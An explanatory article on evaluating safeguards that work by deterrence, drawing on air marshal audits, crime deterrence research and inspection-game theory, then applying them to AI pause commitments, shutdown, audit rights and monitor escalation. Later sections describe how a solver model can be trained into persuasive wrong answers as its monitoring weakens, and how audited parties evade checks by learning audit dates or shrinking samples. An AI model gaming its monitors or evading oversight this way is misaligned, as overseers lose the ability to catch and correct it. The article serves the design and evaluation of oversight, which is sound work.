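# How to evaluate safety controls that work mainly by deterrence

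## What a deterrent safeguard is and why its success leaves no record

A deterrent safeguard is a control that works mainly by leading people, organisations or AI systems to expect consequences if they break a rule, so that they choose not to. Tax audits work largely this way. A revenue authority examines a small share of returns and relies on the possibility of an audit to keep other filers honest. Arms inspections, random drug tests and speed cameras work the same way, as do several safeguards for advanced AI, including developers' promises to pause development, shutdown mechanisms, audit rights, and procedures for passing a monitor's alert to someone with the power to act on it.

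Deterrent safeguards are hard to evaluate. A filter that blocks a malicious file leaves an entry in a log, but when a deterrent works, the person who might have broken the rule does something else, usually without telling anyone, so there is nothing to log. Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, and even public bodies with large budgets and long experience have found this difficult.

### The air marshals

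The US Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on selected passenger flights. It cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covers the service and five other measures that protect passenger flights. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the service, told the auditors that deterring attacks was one of the marshals' primary contributions, but they had no data on whether the marshals deterred anyone.

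TSA had no data on deterrence for any of the six measures. Officials said that the deterrent effect was hard to model, measure and quantify. TSA staff did carry out roughly 12,000 covert tests a year, and the agency had figures, of uneven quality, on how well four of the six measures caught or stopped threats. For the marshals, it had an index of how far the service met its targets for covering flights, but GAO pointed out that this index tracks activity and provides little evidence of effect.

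Air marshal officials cited the absence of hijackings of US carriers since 2002 as evidence of deterrence, but they had nothing specific to connect it to the marshals. Hardened cockpit doors and TSA's screening of passengers and bags over the same period could also explain it. Other officials pointed to a 2014 article in an online al-Qaeda magazine that advised attackers to avoid airports with a certain countermeasure. This is better evidence because it comes from the people the measure was supposed to deter, but it is a single article and covers only one measure.

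GAO recommended that TSA explore and pursue ways to assess deterrence, with the air marshals as the top priority, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed. Between 2018 and 2021, TSA analysts studied "threat shifting", or how adversaries change their plans in response to the defences they perceive. The studies covered checkpoint screening, explosives detection for checked bags, and the air marshals. In 2021 the department's science directorate also studied whether the deterrent effect of dog teams is measurable. TSA officials said the results informed decisions about countermeasures, including a possible screening requirement for aviation workers, and GAO marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented". GAO's testimony *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) repeats that assessment.

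Neither account of the outcome contains an estimate of how much the marshals deter. The recommendation asked TSA only to pursue methods, so TSA could implement it without producing an estimate, but a reader who saw only the word "implemented" might conclude that someone had measured the effect. In July 2024 the department's inspector general concluded that TSA still lacked baseline goals for measuring the effectiveness of the marshals' day-to-day work, according to Government Executive's *TSA hasn't assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border* (2024). The loan of 1,114 marshals to the Mexican border between 2019 and 2023 had prompted the review. TSA objected that it assesses risks daily. The inspector general found no sign that the loans had changed the number of flights with marshals aboard, although marshals who had gone to the border believed that they had. Even a clear answer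 to that question would have shown only how many flights were covered, and not how potential hijackers perceived that coverage.

### Preventing, detecting and deterring

Security textbooks sort controls by purpose. One published by Manning defines preventive controls as those that stop incidents, detective controls as those that identify them, and deterrent controls as those that discourage attempts, and adds that a single control may serve several functions. For example, an air marshal can prevent a hijacking by overpowering the hijacker, or deter one if the would-be hijacker suspects a marshal might be on board and never buys a ticket.

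Evidence that a safeguard performs one function well does not show that it performs another well. A covert tester who carries a dummy bomb to a checkpoint shows whether the screeners find it, but not whether the checkpoint deters attackers, because the tester was ordered to go and an attacker has to decide to. ALERT's *Deterrence, Hardening and Displacement* (2017), a set of slides from an October aviation security workshop, states that standard methods of measuring countermeasures, including TSA's thousands of covert tests, do not fully apply to deterrence.

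*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime and punishment, separates general deterrence, the effect of the threat of punishment, from specific deterrence, the effect of having experienced it. For inspections, general deterrence acts on the firms that the inspector has not visited and specific deterrence on those that the inspector has. The two effects can differ, even in direction. Nagin and his co-authors concluded that prison, compared with sentences served outside it, either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it, while the police may deter an offence by being visible, without arresting anybody.

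If people seldom trigger a safeguard, nearly all of its benefit must come from deterring those who have never faced its consequences. Following up with the few who have will miss most of its effect.

### The counterfactual effect

The quantity that an evaluator wants is the counterfactual effect of the safeguard, the difference between the violations that would have occurred without it and those that occur with it:

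E = V₀ − V₁

Here V₀ is the number of violations over some period without the safeguard, and V₁ is the number over the same period with it. At most one of them can be observed. While the marshals fly, TSA can at best count V₁. If Congress abolished the service, TSA could begin to count V₀, but it could compare that count only with V₁ from an earlier period, when the attackers, the airlines and the politics were all different.

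Researchers get round this by finding a group that resembles the deterred group in everything except the threat. Nagin describes a study of California's "three strikes" law in which Helland and Tabarrok compared two groups. People in the first had two convictions for serious offences and faced a very long sentence for a third. People in the second had also stood trial for a second serious offence but were convicted of a lesser one. The groups were alike in age, race and time in prison, but arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes. The comparison group stands in for V₀, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the two groups resemble each other.

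Sometimes no adequate stand-in exists. US states count their homicides carefully, and some use the death penalty while others do not. Yet the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* reports that the National Academy of Sciences judged the research uninformative about whether the penalty raises homicide rates, lowers them or has no effect. Plentiful data on V₁ did not make up for the lack of a credible V₀. Attacks on aircraft are also rare, as ALERT notes, so even a well-chosen comparison would have few events to compare.

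The formula also doesn't specify which violations to count. *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, a RAND paper by Morral, discusses risk transfer, in which a successful deterrent increases the danger to another target, possibly one that the defender values highly. The ALERT slides list four ways in which an attacker may shift: to a later time, a softer target, a less detectable but less reliable tactic, or a larger commitment of resources. Some of these shifts help the defender, because a delay gives investigators time and a cruder bomb may fail. An evaluator who counts violations only at the protected site will credit the safeguard with preventing every attack that moved to another target.

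### What zero incidents can mean

We can observe only part of V₁. If d is the share of violations detected, the number on record is R = d × V₁, and a record of zero is consistent with very different values of the other quantities.

Suppose a company forbids staff to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, to a private device, and a year passes with no recorded breach. The incident report would be the same in each of three cases. Ten employees may have considered copying the weights and been stopped by fear of discovery, in which case the safeguard prevented ten breaches. Perhaps nobody was tempted, and it prevented none. Or ten employees may have been tempted and all made copies without being logged, in which case the safeguard also prevented none.

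Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the incident log. To judge how much temptation there was, evaluators can look at what people stood to gain, what happened before the safeguard existed, and what happens in similar places that lack it. To judge how well violations are detected, they can plant known violations and count how many are found. The length of the quiet period also provides some evidence, but how much depends on how often temptation arises and how many of the resulting violations would be detected.

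Recorded incidents can even rise when violations fall. Suppose a new monitor raises the share of violations detected from 10 to 80 per cent and, by frightening people, cuts actual violations from 20 to 5. Recorded incidents would rise from 2 to 4, and a manager who judged the monitor by that count would conclude that it had made matters worse.

### Why the cases that do occur are a poor sample

Students of military deterrence had difficulty when they tried to learn from the occasions on which somebody tested a threat. These occasions are few but visible, so an evaluator could ask how often the threat held.

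Paul Huth and Bruce Russett assembled 58 crises since 1885 in which one state, the challenger, threatened another, and a third state, the defender, warned the challenger off. They counted 34 successes, almost 60 per cent. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, re-examined the cases and rejected most of them. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, reports that they accepted only ten as proper deterrence encounters and at most two of those as successes.

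The two pairs of researchers agreed on what deterrence was but differed over how to establish that a challenger had meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on behaviour, such as troop movements and public statements. Lebow and Stein wanted stronger historical evidence of serious intent because, they argued, states move troops for many reasons. The dispute also involved a counterfactual, since a researcher who calls a case a success has to argue that the challenger would have gone further without the warning. Lebow and Stein say in a note that their analysis does not cover what would have happened without vigorous deterrence, but Fearon observes that they discarded many cases on such counterfactual grounds.

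He himself explains the gap between 34 in 58 and 2 in 10 by how crises get onto the list. Scholars of international relations use "general deterrence" to mean preventing any challenge, and "immediate deterrence" to mean trying to stop a challenger who has already made a threat. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) write that once a crisis has erupted, general deterrence has failed. A list of crises therefore includes only cases in which general deterrence failed, and the challengers are on it because they chose to mount a challenge.

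The argument is that a leader who makes a threat and then backs down suffers politically at home. A leader who expects the defender to fight therefore has reason to start a crisis only when the prize is worth a war, while one who expects no resistance risks little by making a threat. So when the defender's commitment was plain beforehand, opportunists stay away, and the few challengers who remain are determined and will probably not retreat. When the commitment looked doubtful, many of the challengers are opportunists, who back down when they meet a firm response. Across a set of crises, more credible warnings therefore fail more often, even though greater credibility would help in any single case, other things being equal. Lebow and Stein kept only the crises with credible threats, and so selected the cases in which the challenger was hardest to deter.

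Fearon illustrates this with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela and thought American resistance highly unlikely. The United States massed ships in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although historians still argue about whether the American threat was serious. In 1914 German leaders recognised the risk of Russian intervention when they backed Austria against Serbia, and soon afterwards the chancellor privately put the odds at about even. When Russia mobilised, German leaders believed it would fight but went ahead anyway.

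*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) reports an earlier statistical test using Huth and Russett's own data. If challengers select themselves, warnings during a crisis should fail more often when there were visible signs of commitment beforehand that predict the defender will fight. A military alliance between the defender and the threatened state correlated at +0.17 with the defender's fighting and at −0.12 with the warning's success. For geographical closeness, the figures were +0.44 and −0.17. For trade, they were +0.45 and about zero, which fits less well because the second figure should be negative. These correlations are weak and come from only 24 and 58 cases, so they support the theory but don't establish it.

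The same paper gives an example in which selection makes the deterrent look more effective than it was. After 1945, warnings from defenders with nuclear weapons worked in 12 of 15 crises, compared with 2 of 9 for defenders without them. Fearon finds at most two cases in which a nuclear threat could have frightened the challenger into retreat. The warnings worked so often because challengers had mostly probed remote interests and had never challenged a nuclear power over something it was sure to fight for. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others.

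Later researchers have tried to account for this problem in their methods, but their data still omit the crises that never began. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a new list of crises from 1895 to 1985 and includes compromise as an outcome between success and failure. Signorino and Tarar (2006) fitted a statistical model that represents the strategic choices directly.

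When a safeguard has a short history of use, its record can make it look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose developers have given way in nine out of ten disputes over an auditor's requests for documents. They may fear the auditor. Or they may have contested only requests where they did not much mind losing, while the auditor, expecting a fight, never asked for the important files.

### Four safeguards in AI

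A pause commitment is a developer's published promise to stop or slow the training or deployment of a model if a stated condition is met, such as tests showing a dangerous ability for which the company has no adequate protection. A shutdown mechanism is any means of halting a running model, from a software command to cutting the power. Audit rights entitle an outsider, under a contract or a law, to inspect a developer's records, systems or premises. Escalation means that a monitor, which may be a person or another program, watches what a model does and raises alerts that go to people or systems with the authority to stop the activity.

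| Safeguard | Whom it should deter | From what | By what consequence | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | The developer and its managers | Pressing on past a stated danger level without the promised protections | A halted project, or public blame and lost trust if the company breaks its word | Executives or directors, who must declare that the condition has arrived; outsiders, who must respond to a breach |
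| Shutdown mechanism | An AI model, or a person misusing one | Acting outside permitted limits | The end of the run, or the loss of access | An operator with both the authority and the technical means |
| Audit rights | A developer, or a rival that has signed the same agreement | Misreporting test results or hiding a training run | Exposure, a fine, or the loss of a contract | The auditor, who must ask; the regulator or customer, who must penalise |
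| Escalation of monitor alerts | An AI model, or an employee working through one | Forbidden actions in the course of ordinary work, such as tampering with logs | Interruption and investigation, then retraining for a model or dismissal for an employee | The reviewer who passes the alert on, and the manager who stops the activity |

The four safeguards depend on deterrence to different degrees. A shutdown mechanism can end a dangerous run even if the prospect of a shutdown never influenced anyone, so it has preventive value that engineers can test directly. An audit right that nobody fears does little between audits. The pause commitment is unusual because the developer has to carry out the threat against itself and bear the losses.

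Evaluators can presume that companies dislike fines and employees dislike dismissal, but they need evidence about a particular AI model to know whether the prospect of shutdown or retraining influences it at all.

### The deterrence chain

For a threat to be real, several things have to happen in order. Someone or something must detect the violation. The report must reach a person with authority (escalation). That person must choose to impose the consequence, and the organisation must then be able to execute the choice. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment in the same way, as the product of a series of conditional probabilities: the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction given arrest, and so on. For a safeguard:

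P = P(detection) × P(escalation, given detection) × P(decision, given escalation) × P(execution, given decision)

If each of the four links holds nine times in ten, P is about 0.66. If the monitor, the reporting line and the off switch stay that reliable but managers go through with a shutdown in only one case in five, P drops to about 0.15, and no improvement to the monitor can raise it above 0.2. P can't exceed the reliability of the weakest link, which is a reason to test the links separately before spending money on any one of them.

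Detection and escalation call for different tests. Evaluators can measure detection with synthetic triggers, which are artificial violations planted in normal operations, and with red-team drills, in which a team plays an adversary and tries to get past the defence. Synthetic triggers can also test escalation, provided the evaluator checks whether the alert reaches the intended desk, not just whether the monitor fires.

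The decision to act is harder to test in a drill, because a manager who knows that the case is artificial gives up nothing by ordering a halt. Rehearsals help show who believes they have the authority to decide. Other evidence comes from written rules, the decision-makers' incentives, and what they did on earlier occasions when acting required a sacrifice. An engineer can test execution directly by pulling the switch, and an auditor can do so by asking for the files. Enough trials yield an estimate of the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard fails when someone needs it.

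The last link is the potential violator's belief. A threat deters when the violator expects to lose more than they gain, which depends on perceived risk, the violator's own estimate of P. Tyler (2025) reads the literature as showing that risk estimates often, though not always, affect how frequently people break rules, and that the likelihood of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin narrows the point to the likelihood of being caught, partly because a person can lose friends, standing and work through arrest alone.

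Staff may underestimate or overestimate a monitor. A company may have an excellent monitor that its staff have never heard of, which will catch people without deterring them. Or staff may fear a monitor that has been switched off for months, which will deter them until someone tests it. Evaluators therefore can't infer deterrence from a safeguard passing every test of detection, escalation, decision and execution, or assume from a deterrent effect observed today that the machinery behind it works.

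To test belief, evaluators have to study the people or systems that the safeguard is aimed at. The ALERT slides propose tracking adversaries' awareness of a measure, including their chatter in public and private media, and list properties likely to affect that awareness, such as how visible, frequent, credible and unpredictable the measure is. Researchers at a government-funded centre on the economics of terrorism suggested to GAO that covert testers could choose their own method of attack, which would show which defences a would-be attacker prefers to avoid. Surveys are simpler, but people may report a different belief without changing their behaviour. In a study by Hjalmarsson that Nagin reviews, young American men put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age at which adult courts take over, but there was no convincing evidence that they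 offended less. Evaluators who survey perceived risk therefore also need data on behaviour, ideally from a setting where an inspector has raised the threat for some parties but not others.

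## Modelling the decision to violate with inspection games

Before measuring beliefs or behaviour, an evaluator can work out how large a threat would have to be to deter anyone. The economist Gary Becker supplied the usual starting point in an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In money terms, and for someone who is indifferent to risk, a threat deters when

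P × F > g

Here g is the gain from the violation, F is the penalty, and P is the chance that the penalty follows, which is the product of the probabilities of the links in the deterrence chain. If a violation is worth 10 and the penalty is 50, P has to exceed 20 per cent, but if the penalty is 1,000, P only has to exceed 1 per cent.

The two threats have the same expected penalty at those thresholds, but people may not respond to them equally. Becker shows that raising the chance of conviction deters more than an equal percentage rise in the penalty if offenders like risk, and less if they dislike it. He reports that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the penalty, and that early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States usually showed the same. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk. Nagin points out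 that a person can lose friends and work just by being arrested, which could also explain the pattern even if offenders don't like risk.

Becker treats the chance of conviction as something society chooses and pays for. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few heavily, because police and courts cost money and raising a fine need not. The political economist Spengler summarises the recommendation as a maximum penalty with minimum detection effort. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but convicted relatively few offenders.

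Inspection games also model the inspector's decision about whether to inspect. A tax office that expects honest returns has little reason to check them, so P may depend on how people respond to the threat.

### Solving the two-by-two game

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) describe an inspection game as a mathematical model in which one party, usually with limited resources, verifies that another is following rules it may have an interest in breaking. They exclude quality control because faulty parts do not act strategically. In the simplest version, one inspector and one inspectee each choose between two actions without seeing the other's choice.

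Suppose a regulator can audit a developer's safety test results, and the developer can falsify them. A developer that falsifies the results gains g if the regulator doesn't audit, and suffers a net loss of f if an audit exposes the falsification. Because f is net of the gain, Becker's penalty F equals g + f. An audit costs the regulator c, and catching a falsified result is worth b, which is more than c. In each cell below, the developer's payoff comes first.

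| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer falsifies | −f, b − c | g, 0 |
| Developer complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always complies, the regulator saves money by never auditing. If the regulator never audits, the developer gains by falsifying. That gives the regulator a reason to audit, which gives the developer a reason to comply. Rauhut and Junker (2009) compare the situation to a penalty kick in football in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The goalkeeper wants to match the kicker's choice of side and the kicker wants to avoid a match, so both have to be unpredictable.

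In equilibrium each side therefore acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other side no better option. The regulator's audit rate p must make the developer indifferent between falsifying and complying. Complying pays 0, so falsifying must also pay 0 on average:

(1 − p)g − pf = 0, which gives p* = g/(g + f)

The developer's violation rate q must make the regulator indifferent between auditing and staying at home. Staying at home pays 0, so:

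qb − c = 0, which gives q* = c/b

In this example, the developer gains 10 (g) from falsifying if there is no audit and loses 40 (f) if there is one. An audit costs the regulator 1 (c), and catching a falsification is worth 20 (b) to it. The regulator audits 20 per cent of the time, because an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 exactly balances a 20 per cent chance of losing 40. The developer falsifies 5 per cent of the time, because a 5 per cent chance of a catch worth 20 equals the audit's cost of 1.

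If the developer's loss doubles to 80, the audit rate falls to 10/90, or about 11 per cent, but the violation rate stays at 5 per cent because its formula does not include the penalty. Each side randomises to keep the other indifferent, so its behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs.

### Inspections that miss violations

So far every audit has found whatever there was to find. Suppose instead that an audit exposes a real violation with probability s, and that a developer who escapes exposure keeps the gain. The two formulas become:

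p* = g/(s(g + f)) and q* = c/(sb)

If an audit has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation that has occurred, the regulator has to audit 40 per cent of the time and the developer falsifies 10 per cent of the time. Weaker audits raise both the audit rate and the falsification rate.

| Change from the first example | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Loss if caught doubles, to 80 | 11% | 5% |
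| Gain doubles, to 20 | 33% | 5% |
| Cost of an audit halves, to 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Value of a catch doubles, to 40 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Audits find half of violations | 40% | 10% |

The formula can also give a p* above 1, in which case no audit rate is high enough to deter falsifying. In the example this happens when s is below 20 per cent. If audits find 15 per cent of violations and the regulator audits every time, falsifying still brings an average gain of 8.5 and an average loss of 6.

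The same limit applies to the rest of the deterrence chain. In the earlier example, managers carried out the penalty in only one case in five, and the whole chain worked about 15 per cent of the time. A violator facing these payoffs would go ahead even if the monitor watched everything. If each of the other links works nine times in ten, detection has to succeed at least 27 per cent of the time for the whole chain to reach the 20 per cent threshold.

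False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they punish some developers who comply. Suppose audits detect 90 per cent of real violations but also wrongly find 10 per cent of honest developers guilty, who suffer the same loss of 40. The false alarms raise the threshold from about 22 per cent to about 24 per cent. If audits found honest and dishonest developers guilty equally often, they would give nobody a reason to comply.

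### The penalty paradox

The political scientist George Tsebelis applied the game to police and criminals in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) and reached the conclusion in its title. He later obtained the same result in a model where both sides lack information about each other and in another with more than two strategies. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), he writes that penalties at equilibrium "do not affect crime but instead affect police behavior".

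A heavier penalty can nonetheless look like a success in the records. Suppose a developer has 1,000 occasions to falsify a result and does so on 5 per cent of them, producing 50 falsified results. With the loss at 40, the regulator audits a fifth of all results and catches 10 of the falsified ones. With the loss at 80, it audits a ninth and catches between 5 and 6. Recorded violations nearly halve, but undetected ones rise from 40 to about 44. An evaluator who sees detections fall after a penalty increase should therefore check whether inspections fell too.

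The paradox depends on the structure of the game. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises Tsebelis's game using criminal justice research, mostly from the United Kingdom, and finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. In the revised game, rewarding people who obey the law reduces offending more reliably than punishing offenders more severely.

Rauhut and Junker object on psychological grounds, doubting that people know their opponents' payoffs or can adjust their own behaviour until the opponent is exactly indifferent. The theory requires a thief to steal less often when inspections become cheaper for the police, even though the thief's own gains and penalties have not changed. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether people behave this way.

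### Laboratory tests

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for this purpose. Rauhut and Junker analysed data from 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants earned money in a knowledge quiz, and the computer then randomly assigned them to be inspectees or inspectors for 30 rounds. Each round, it formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. An inspectee could steal from the other inspectee, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one inspectee and could spend 5 points to find out whether that person had stolen, receiving 10 points for uncovering a theft.

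The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the light punishment and others with the heavy one, so the researchers could separate the effect of punishment from that of practice. Thieves kept what they stole, so in theory the inspection rate should be the gain divided by the punishment. That is 5/6, or 83 per cent, under the light punishment and 5/25, or 20 per cent, under the heavy one. The theft rate should be the inspection cost divided by the reward, which is 50 per cent under both.

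| | Light punishment | Heavy punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted inspection rate | 83% | 20% |
| Observed inspection rate | Below the prediction | Above the prediction |
| Predicted theft rate | 50% | 50% |
| Observed theft rate | Above the prediction | Below the prediction |

Inspectors inspected less when the punishment was heavy, as Tsebelis's argument implies, although the change was smaller than predicted. But inspectees also stole less, which the theory rules out. Both effects were statistically significant, and punishment affected theft more than it affected inspection.

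Under the heavy punishment, inspectors checked more often than the predicted 20 per cent of the time, so stealing lost money on average and many people stopped. Under the light punishment, they checked less often than the predicted 83 per cent, so stealing paid. Rauhut and Junker compared the results with simulations of players who perceive their surroundings imperfectly or decide partly at random, and concluded that punishment deters because people reason strategically only to a limited extent.

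The experiment is therefore a reason for an evaluator to take seriously the risk that heavier penalties will reduce inspection, but not a reason to assume that they won't reduce violations. It doesn't show how large either effect would be in a company or a government, because the stakes were small, the inspectors paid for each inspection themselves, and everyone learned after each round what their opponent had done, whereas real inspectees often never learn whether anyone was watching.

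*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) later examined inspectors' incentives. Rauhut describes a "strategic incentive effect", in which changing one player's incentives alters only the other player's behaviour if both try to outsmart each other. Stronger incentives to inspect should then reduce crime without increasing inspection. In other experiments, where employers inspect workers and choose whether to punish or reward them, rewards have worked better than sanctions.

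### Inspectors who commit themselves

In the game so far, the inspector decides afresh each time. In 1966 Michael Maschler examined what happens if the inspector announces an inspection rate beforehand and must keep to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, argue that it applies naturally to inspections. This makes sense because an inspector can publish a policy, while an inspectee can hardly announce a plan to break the rules.

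Suppose the regulator commits to auditing 21 per cent of the time, just above the 20 per cent threshold. Falsifying then earns the developer an average of 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40 = −0.5, while complying earns 0. A developer that believes the commitment will comply every time, so the violation rate drops from 5 per cent to zero with almost the same amount of auditing.

This works only if, at the threshold rate, the inspector's expected payoff is higher when the inspectee complies than when it violates (von Stengel, 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*). The regulator in the first table does not meet this condition, because its payoffs include a reward for catching violations but no harm from the violations themselves. At a 20 per cent audit rate, its expected payoff per occasion would be 3.8 if the developer always cheated and −0.2 if it never did, so it would have no reason to announce a rate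 that stopped the cheating.

Most models avoid this by assuming, as Maschler did, that even a caught violation is worse for the inspector than compliance, because it means that the inspection regime has failed. Suppose that the regulator loses 30 from a missed violation and 10 from a caught one, plus the cost of the audit. Catching a violation still saves it 20, so without commitment the audit rate stays at 20 per cent and the violation rate at 5 per cent, and the regulator loses 1.5 per occasion. If it commits itself to auditing 21 per cent of the time, it loses only 0.21, the cost of the audits.

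The promise is hard to keep because once the developer complies every time, audits find no violations and the regulator would save money by quietly stopping them. Von Stengel notes that an inspector without the power to commit would respond to certain compliance by not inspecting. The developer can work this out too, and will disregard an announcement that nothing enforces.

An evaluator therefore has to check whether the inspector is bound to its inspection rate, as well as what that rate is. Suppose two regulators each audited 21 per cent of developers last year. The first is required by statute to choose its targets by lottery, and parliament has fixed its budget for ten years. The second decides each month whether an audit seems worthwhile. If every developer behaves well for two years, the first will still audit 21 per cent of them, but the second may stop. The evaluator can find out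 who has the authority to lower the rate, whether the budget has survived earlier periods in which audits found no violations, and whether those subject to inspection can verify that the lottery took place. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" with a probability that the other side can check.

Commitment also restores Becker's conclusion about penalties. If the audit rate stays at 21 per cent whatever happens, a loss of 40 deters developers whose gain is below about 11, and a loss of 80 deters those whose gain is below about 21. The penalty paradox applies when inspectors can respond to good behaviour by inspecting less.

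Committing to a fixed number of inspections is weaker than committing to a fixed rate. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an inspectee who can count the visits. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and the penalty for a caught violation equals the gain from an undetected one. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one quarter, then, if the inspection is still unused, in the second with probability one third, and otherwise in the third. If the inspector commits to this plan, the inspectee complies until the inspection and then violates in every remaining period, for an average of 0.75 violations. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall inspection frequency, implemented with a public randomising device, instead of a number of visits.

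*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models inspections over time in which tests can raise false alarms. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee still acts legally when the inspector announces its procedures in advance.

When an authority delegates inspection, it may not be able to tell whether the inspector is inspecting as promised. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees how many offenders the inspector catches, but not how hard the inspector looks or how many offenders there are. Five catches might come from checking half of a group with 10 offenders or a tenth of a group with 50. When several levels of effort lead to the same count, the authority can induce only the lowest of them, and raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence. The result reverses if the inspector strongly wants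 to curb offending for its own sake, and the authority can then induce only high levels of effort. An evaluator of a contracted auditor should therefore look for records of effort, such as files opened and hours spent, because findings alone don't show how hard the auditor looked.

### Solvers, auditors and reporting companies

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI, one to the training of models and the other to the regulation of companies. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat two language models as the players. A "solver" answers a question and an "auditor" decides whether to challenge the answer. The solver gains from giving a persuasive wrong answer, because ordinary training can reward plausible guesses. The researchers use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and they do not assume that either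 model thinks about rewards.

In their equilibrium, the auditor's rate of checking equals the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between the rewards for good and bad answers. The solver's rate of bad answers is

(cost of an audit + cost of a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If false alarms cause no loss, this reduces to c/b, as in the game between the regulator and the developer. Stronger penalties for bad answers therefore lower the rate of checking but do not change the rate of bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a system can come to look safe while the pressure to monitor it weakens. They also show that training will not in general settle at this equilibrium, so they propose adjusting the rewards during training.

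They tested the proposal on Qwen2.5-Coder, a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to make the program fail. After each stage of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on the pair's performance. The share of all attempts in which the solver offered a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. With fixed rewards, it ended at 59.8 or 60.8 per cent, and training the solver alone left it at 62.2 per cent.

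On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the solver gave wrong programs 56.8 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for a model trained under one of the fixed schemes. This was partly because the solver declined far more often, and it also solved fewer tasks than that model. Each method had a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences. The experiment also compared whole reward schemes, so it doesn't isolate how a larger penalty affects auditing. The useful inference for an evaluator comes from the theory, which suggests that if developers train a monitor alongside the model it watches, somebody should test the monitor again after the model's behaviour improves.

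*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models companies that report to a regulator year after year, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. The simulation has 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports. In each round, a company reports a figure between 0 and 1 and the size of the sample behind it. The auditor chooses which rounds to check. In those rounds, it compares the reported figure with the true figure and raises a flag if the gap is larger than sampling error would explain.

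A company that inflates every report by 0.05 is flagged at the first audit, but none of the five audit policies that Burnat and Davidson tried ever caught a company that knew the audit dates, reported honestly in those rounds and inflated the rest. One of the policies increased the number of audits after a suspicious report, but this company never submitted one.

In a follow-up variant, the company knew that the auditor would check four rounds chosen at random, but not which four. The auditor caught both tactics tested in all 30 simulated runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds when the company inflated every report and 2.1 when it tried to guess the dates. An inspector who wants to lead should therefore publish the probability of an inspection and keep the dates secret.

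More frequent audits did not help against another tactic, shrinking the sample. A company that cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 widened the margin for sampling error from about 0.03 to about 0.10, enough to hide an inflation of 0.05 even if the auditor checked every round. In the inspection game, this lowers s, the chance that an audit finds a violation. Requiring a sample of at least 500 exposed the company at the first audit, but the same rule would flag an honest company with a small population to report on.

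Burnat and Davidson chose their numbers to make each tactic work and did not fit them to any real platform. They also gave the company no gains or penalties, so the benchmark can show that an audit policy has a gap but not whether a company would find the gap worth exploiting.

### Thresholds and unknown payoffs

Gains and penalties are the hardest inputs to obtain. Avenhaus and Krieger's book distinguishes technical parameters, such as the probability of detection, from political ones. Technical parameters are enough to model how soon an inspector will find a violation that is assumed to happen. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, aims to deter states from diverting material "by the risk of early detection", and modelling deterrence also requires estimates of how much a state values the material and how much it fears exposure. Synthetic triggers can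 give an estimate of s, but not of g.

An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by turning the calculation round. Instead of guessing the gain and working out the audit rate, take the audit rate and work out the largest gain that it deters. With audits that find everything, this is

g_max = f × p/(1 − p)

At an audit rate of 30 per cent and a loss of 40, a developer breaks even on a violation when the gain is about 17. The evaluator can then ask people who know the industry whether a developer could plausibly gain more than that by falsifying a result. If they say the gain could be ten times larger, the evaluator doesn't need a precise figure. If their estimates range from 5 to 40, the required audit rate ranges from 11 to 50 per cent, and a regulator that audits 30 per cent of the time can't know whether it is auditing enough.

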